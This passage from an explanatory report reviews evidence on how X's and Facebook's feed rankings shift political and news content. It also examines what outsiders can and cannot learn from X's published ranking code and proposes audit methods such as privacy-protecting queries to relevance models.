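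The effect on polarisation is statistically significant at the 5% level, but polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and only 3,739 people answered the last survey. This would be weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because Piccardi and colleagues had found a shift in the same direction with a different ranking.

### Do outside audits of X agree?

The best comparison is with the audit by Morosini and colleagues, who ran AI-driven test accounts on X in November 2024. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts of both feeds from several hundred participants. This part of their study does not depend on random assignment, since it compares two feeds for the same person, as Milli and colleagues had done. Dividing their estimated differences by the chronological shares gives amplification:

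| Type of post | Participants, 2023: share of chronological feed | Participants, 2023: amplification | Test accounts, 2024: share of chronological feed | Test accounts, 2024: amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | +8% | 38.0% | +14% |
| Right-leaning | 14.6% | +20% | 14.9% | +23% |
| Left-leaning | 32.0% | +3% | 6.5% | −6%† |

† The 95% interval includes zero.

The two studies agree closely about right-leaning posts, despite very different baselines. Left-leaning posts outnumbered right-leaning ones by two to one in the participants' chronological feeds, while the opposite was true for the test accounts. The studies were also more than a year apart, and Musk endorsed Trump in between. X's ranking favoured the right in both studies, compared with a chronological feed. Twitter's own holdout experiment had found the same for most mainstream parties in 2020, before Musk owned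 the platform.

The findings on news also agree. Posts by news organisations made up 26.7% of the participants' chronological feeds but only 11.3% of their ranked ones, an amplification of −58%. News organisations were also among those that lost the most visibility in the February 2023 feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues analysed. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) randomly restricted X users to one of the two feeds after a week of observation, and also found less news in the ranked feed. The news that remained was slightly more reliable and less extreme.

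Milli and colleagues' audit and Gauthier and colleagues' data appear to disagree about posts from the other side. In the audit, ranking increased the share of political tweets from the reader's opponents by much more than the share from the reader's own side. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, this holds only for Democrats, for whom conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of political content. Among Republicans and independents, the conservative share also rose, from 52.4% to 54.2%. Milli and colleagues' participants leaned Democratic, so a ranking that favoured the right would have shown many of them more posts from opponents, which could account for at least part of the audit's result.

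The effects on polarisation are also easier to reconcile than they seem. By Milli and colleagues' figures, hostility towards opponents was about 17% less common among political tweets in the chronological feed than in the ranked one, whereas Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. If the effect is proportional to the reduction, a switch to a chronological feed would warm people's feelings by

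2.1 × 17 ÷ 91 ≈ 0.4 degrees

This comparison is only rough because the two studies define hostility differently. But an effect of that size would probably be too small for Gauthier and colleagues to detect, so their null result does not rule out an effect of hostile posts.

If Facebook's chronological feed had 15.2% more political content than its ranked feed, Facebook's ranking reduced political content by about 13%, whereas X's ranking increased it. Solomon Messing, in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, points out that Facebook's ranking also showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. The Facebook and X results don't conflict, because they come from different companies' software in different years, but they mean that nobody should generalise from one platform to all recommendation algorithms.

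One outside study of Facebook in 2020 seems to directly contradict the experiment, but the two examined different things. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) summarises Bandy and Diakopoulos (2023) as finding, from records of people's web browsing, that Facebook amplified low-quality publishers. Guess and colleagues found less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed. The browsing study looked at Facebook as a whole, including everything that friends and groups share, while the experiment compared two ways of selecting and ordering posts. Facebook could send many people to low-quality publishers even if its ranking held back some of their material.

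### Changing the feed for everyone

None of these experiments changed what publishers post. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta experiment, which could not detect whether ranking shapes attitudes by encouraging people to write different things. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* could not estimate such effects either. Its researchers make the plausible but untested prediction that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation further, because less polarised users share less polarising material and creators would adapt to the new incentives.

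*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses a simulation to try to fill part of the gap. The researchers fitted a model to Italians' retweets of politicians and news outlets on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In the model, what users see depends on what similar users retweeted and how often each account posts, and whether they retweet it depends on their own past behaviour. The researchers then simulated a chronological feed for a growing share of users. When every simulated user had one, retweeting fell modestly, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more. An experiment that surveys individuals could miss the change in overlap, because overlap is a property of the whole network.

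However, the simulation treats the posts of politicians and outlets as fixed, so it also leaves out publishers' reactions. Users in the model can only retweet accounts they retweeted the month before. Its estimates of how separate the audiences were correlated at only 0.61 with the real figures, and it does not cover attitudes.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials rest on assumptions that easily fail when researchers study social media's effects on whole societies. It recommends combining trials with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Page-level series have the advantage of capturing how publishers and other users respond to a change made for everyone. The fall in reactions that Talaga and colleagues recorded when Meta reduced political content included any such response, but it also included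 the effects of elections and the growth of video, which random assignment would have removed.

Researchers may soon be able to experiment more freely on open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and run their own feeds, apps and moderation services. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) describe how such a study could work without asking the company for permission each time. But Bluesky's users differ from those of X or Facebook, and giving a few thousand volunteers a new feed would leave everyone else's unchanged. To estimate the effect of changing the feed for everyone, researchers would have to randomise whole communities that have little contact with one another, and only the company can do that on the largest platforms.

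## Does published source code let outsiders check a feed?

Experiments and test accounts can show that X's ranked feed favours certain posts, but not which part of the software is responsible. Outsiders might be able to identify that part by reading the source code. X is the only major social network to have published any of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

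Twitter's first release of source code, on 31 March 2023, revealed less than Elon Musk suggested when he wrote that anyone would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would show to users. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* pointed out that key parameters, the model weights and the data were missing. A readme file in a companion repository did list values for different kinds of engagement. Bekavac and Mayer recount that these values made one reply worth 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author responded to it. But platforms change such values often, and Twitter had already updated its file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* was published.

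X updated this code in July 2023 and September 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version. Audits rarely inspect source code, and only one of the 176 that Urman and colleagues reviewed had done so. That audit dealt with news apps.

### Tracing the timeline backwards

The 2025 repository contains about 615,000 lines of code, spread over dozens of services. Even someone who read all of it would miss the models and settings that X left out. Bekavac and Mayer therefore began with the finished timeline and worked backwards:

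1. They listed the components that X's help pages and staff described as live or recently changed, such as Grok and the verification badges. They used these statements only to decide where to look.
2. They entered the code at the point where it assembles the For You timeline, and followed its connections to each component on the list.
3. They checked that the current timeline actually reaches the component, and set aside any code that it doesn't.
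4. They traced each signal to its source, or to the point where the trail led out of the repository.
5. They graded each component by how much of it an outsider can inspect, and recorded every broken trail as a "dead end".

They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references, then verified every claim against the code themselves.

| Grade | What an auditor can see | Example |
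|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the value X uses | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III: interface only | That the software requests a result, and what kind | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
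| IV: opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra distribution |

The reputation formula shows how much, and how little, a top grade can mean. X measures how well connected an account is in the network of follows, then calculates

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(connectedness)

rounded and kept between 0 and 100. Anyone can work out that an account with ten times the connectedness gets 12 more points. But in the 2025 timeline this score is only an input to a ranking model that X did not release, so nobody outside can tell what 12 points are worth.

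### Thirteen dead ends

| Missing from the 2025 release | What it would reveal | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The default ranking model, Navi | How X scores posts, and how much badges and Grok's labels count | III |
| An alternative ranking model, Phoenix | Whether and how it ranks posts | III |
| The services that match posts to users' interests | How those interests enter the ranking | III |
| Settings and data for the reputation score | How reputation enters the ranking | II |
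| The prompts and model behind Grok's labels | How Grok produces them | III |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | The full set, including the political categories | IV |
| The ID numbers of Grok's topics | Which topic each score refers to | III |
| The source of the evergreen table | What makes a post evergreen | IV |
| The process that fills the evergreen video index | Which videos X can retrieve regardless of age | III |
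| The source of the gold, grey and legacy badges | How X assigns them | IV |
| The product behind the video carousel | How X finds, filters and ranks those videos | IV |
| The values of the 30 ranking weights | Which kinds of engagement X rewards | II |
| The switches for Grok, Phoenix, the evergreen channels and logging | Which of them run at all | II |

Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings that the 2025 code doesn't define. All of them are in parts of the 2023 software that X left in the repository but the timeline no longer uses. The July 2023 version defines all of these settings, which include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and 17 old engagement weights. An auditor who skipped the third step might have cited this unused code as evidence that X was hiding how it filters competitors.

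The date of the code also matters for the paid badge. In March 2023 the software multiplied the scores of authors with a paid badge by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Neither multiplier is in the 2025 release, where the badge is only one of the ranking model's inputs.

### Ranking, filtering and Grok

Ten of the 13 dead ends have one of the two lowest grades, and Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the parts that decide what to filter and how to rank are the hardest to inspect. Exceptions include the rule that drops posts older than 48 hours, which is fully visible because it consists entirely of code. A ranking model's behaviour depends on numbers it has learned from data, and the released code only sends the model information about a post and receives 15 probabilities back. The spam filter's code is just as uninformative, because it only removes posts that Grok has already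 labelled as spam.

X has legitimate reasons to withhold some details of its recommendation system. Competitors could copy its models, and spammers who knew the exact thresholds could stay just below them. But outsiders can't tell whether these reasons justify a particular omission.

X's use of Grok has made its feed harder to check from published code. The 2025 code can attach 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post, including whether it is spam, violent or "low quality", and how much it resembles "slop". X did not define these terms. For its older abuse classifier, it had at least released the training code and the names of eight categories. The difference is one of degree, because X also withheld that classifier's learned weights and data, and Bekavac and Mayer give it grade III as well.

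A language model may also label the same post differently on a second run. X stores the labels from the first run, so an auditor with Grok's prompts and weights would still need those labels to explain why a post disappeared.

Outsiders can nevertheless learn things from code that no recording of a feed would show. One of Grok's labels marks a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But if X turns on a logging setting, the software records how many posts of each kind it served to each user. The release doesn't show whether X has turned the setting on, or what other systems do with the counts.

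### A known direction and an unknown size

One of the 30 ranking weights applies to the predicted chance that a viewer will report the post. The code allows any value from −20,000 to 0, so an auditor can be sure that this prediction never raises a score. How much it lowers the score depends on a number that X sets elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a post would otherwise score 0.10 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report:

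| Weight | Effect on the score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the default in the code) | 0 | 0.100 |
| −10 | −0.001 | 0.099 |
| −500 | −0.05 | 0.050 |
| −20,000 | −2 | −1.900 |

The same published rule could do nothing, halve a post's score or push the post far down the feed. For 22 of the other weights, the code allows any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so it doesn't even show whether they raise or lower a post's score.

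Even if outsiders knew the weight, they couldn't tell how many views the post loses, because that also depends on the scores of other posts. If its score falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the next-best post has 0.04, it stays in the same place, but if 200 other posts score 0.06, most users will never scroll far enough to see it. For the same reason, the fourfold boost in the 2023 code didn't necessarily bring paying users four times as many views.

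### What X released in 2026

Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the rewritten code that X published in January 2026, so their list of dead ends does not describe what is missing today. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed.

The new version ranks everything with a model adapted from Grok. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that preferences visible in the code of earlier versions are now built into the model. The institute expects a model trained on likes, replies and reposts to favour populists, because their posts provoke so many of them. This is plausible, but confirming it would require testing the trained model.

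Later releases made some testing possible. According to xAI's *x algorithm* (2026), the May update added pre-trained model files and a program that runs the retrieval and ranking stages together. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the filtering code and the working weights on 13 August. X's head of product told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker themselves, according to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

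This is a big improvement because it supplies the current system's weights. Their absence from the 2025 release was one of the most serious obstacles to checking the feed. Researchers have begun to use them. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructs the 2023 ranking and then tests the new weights in the same framework. According to the paper, X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

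Such figures are easy to misread. Only the ratios between weights matter, since halving every weight would leave the posts in the same order. If a like still had its 2023 weight of 0.5, a reply would now be worth 10 likes instead of 27. The score also multiplies each weight by the probability that the viewer will take that action. Antipov's headline is that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like, but if a viewer is 40 times more likely to like the post than to copy its link, the two add the same amount to its score.

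X is also testing a tool that lets users download a record of any visibility-limiting labels their account or posts may have had over the past month. Social Media Today reports that the test covers a random group of accounts at least a year old. Researchers could ask users to donate these files for a rare view of demotion, although they could not tell from a label's name why X applied it.

### Is this the code that runs?

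Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. Even an accurate release soon goes out of date. In March 2023 Musk said that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantial updates to the public repository after its first release.

Researchers could run the published ranker and compare its results with recorded feeds. But they would lack much of the information X has about each user and available post, so a mismatch might only reflect missing inputs. A close match would be reassuring about ordinary accounts, but the comparison could easily miss special treatment of a few accounts, which people suspect Musk's receives.

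A reviewer with access to a platform's servers could check directly whether the published code matches what the platform runs. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase with "no exceptions" and to let third parties verify that it matches what X runs, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted that ten days later, X had not named any auditors or described a procedure.

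### Settings, logs and a way to ask questions

Bekavac and Mayer ask platforms to publish the values of their settings, the prompts and error rates behind language-model labels, and a list of the components in use. They also want platforms to update the published code as the live software changes, so that auditors can date their findings. Logs would show which mechanisms acted on which posts. They suggest measuring the effect of a paid badge by scoring matched posts with the badge switched on and off. The EU's process for accessing non-public data might cover such requests, since the DSA neither mentions nor excludes source code.

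Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose a method that needs no code at all. The auditor would put questions to the platform's relevance estimators, the models that predict how much a post or advertisement will matter to a user:

1. The auditor submits a trial post and a list of users whose relevant characteristic, such as gender, the auditor already knows.
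2. The platform calculates the post's relevance score for each user.
3. The platform adds random noise and returns the noisy scores as a distribution.
4. The auditor tests whether the scores differ between the groups.

Every user is scored on the same post, so who happened to be online and which advertisers were competing for their attention don't affect the comparison. Those factors make it hard to tell whether the algorithm caused a difference in what people saw.

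The noise protects users through differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the answer:

probability of an answer with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability of that answer without it

A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, so the auditor needs more users to reach the same confidence. Imana and colleagues calculated this increase for an audit of whether job advertisements reach equally qualified groups equally. With typical settings, the audit would need about four times as many users as it would without the noise. With any settings, it would need at most 6.34 times as many. Other measures of fairness could require different increases, and repeated questions about the same people would require more noise or a limit on the number of questions.

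The larger obstacle is that a platform has to agree to build and run the interface, or a law has to compel it to. Imana and colleagues had not implemented the system with any platform. The auditor would also have to trust that the scores came from the model in use. The platform computes relevance scores before the final filtering and mixing of the feed, so the auditor would still need logs or recordings to find out what reached people's screens.
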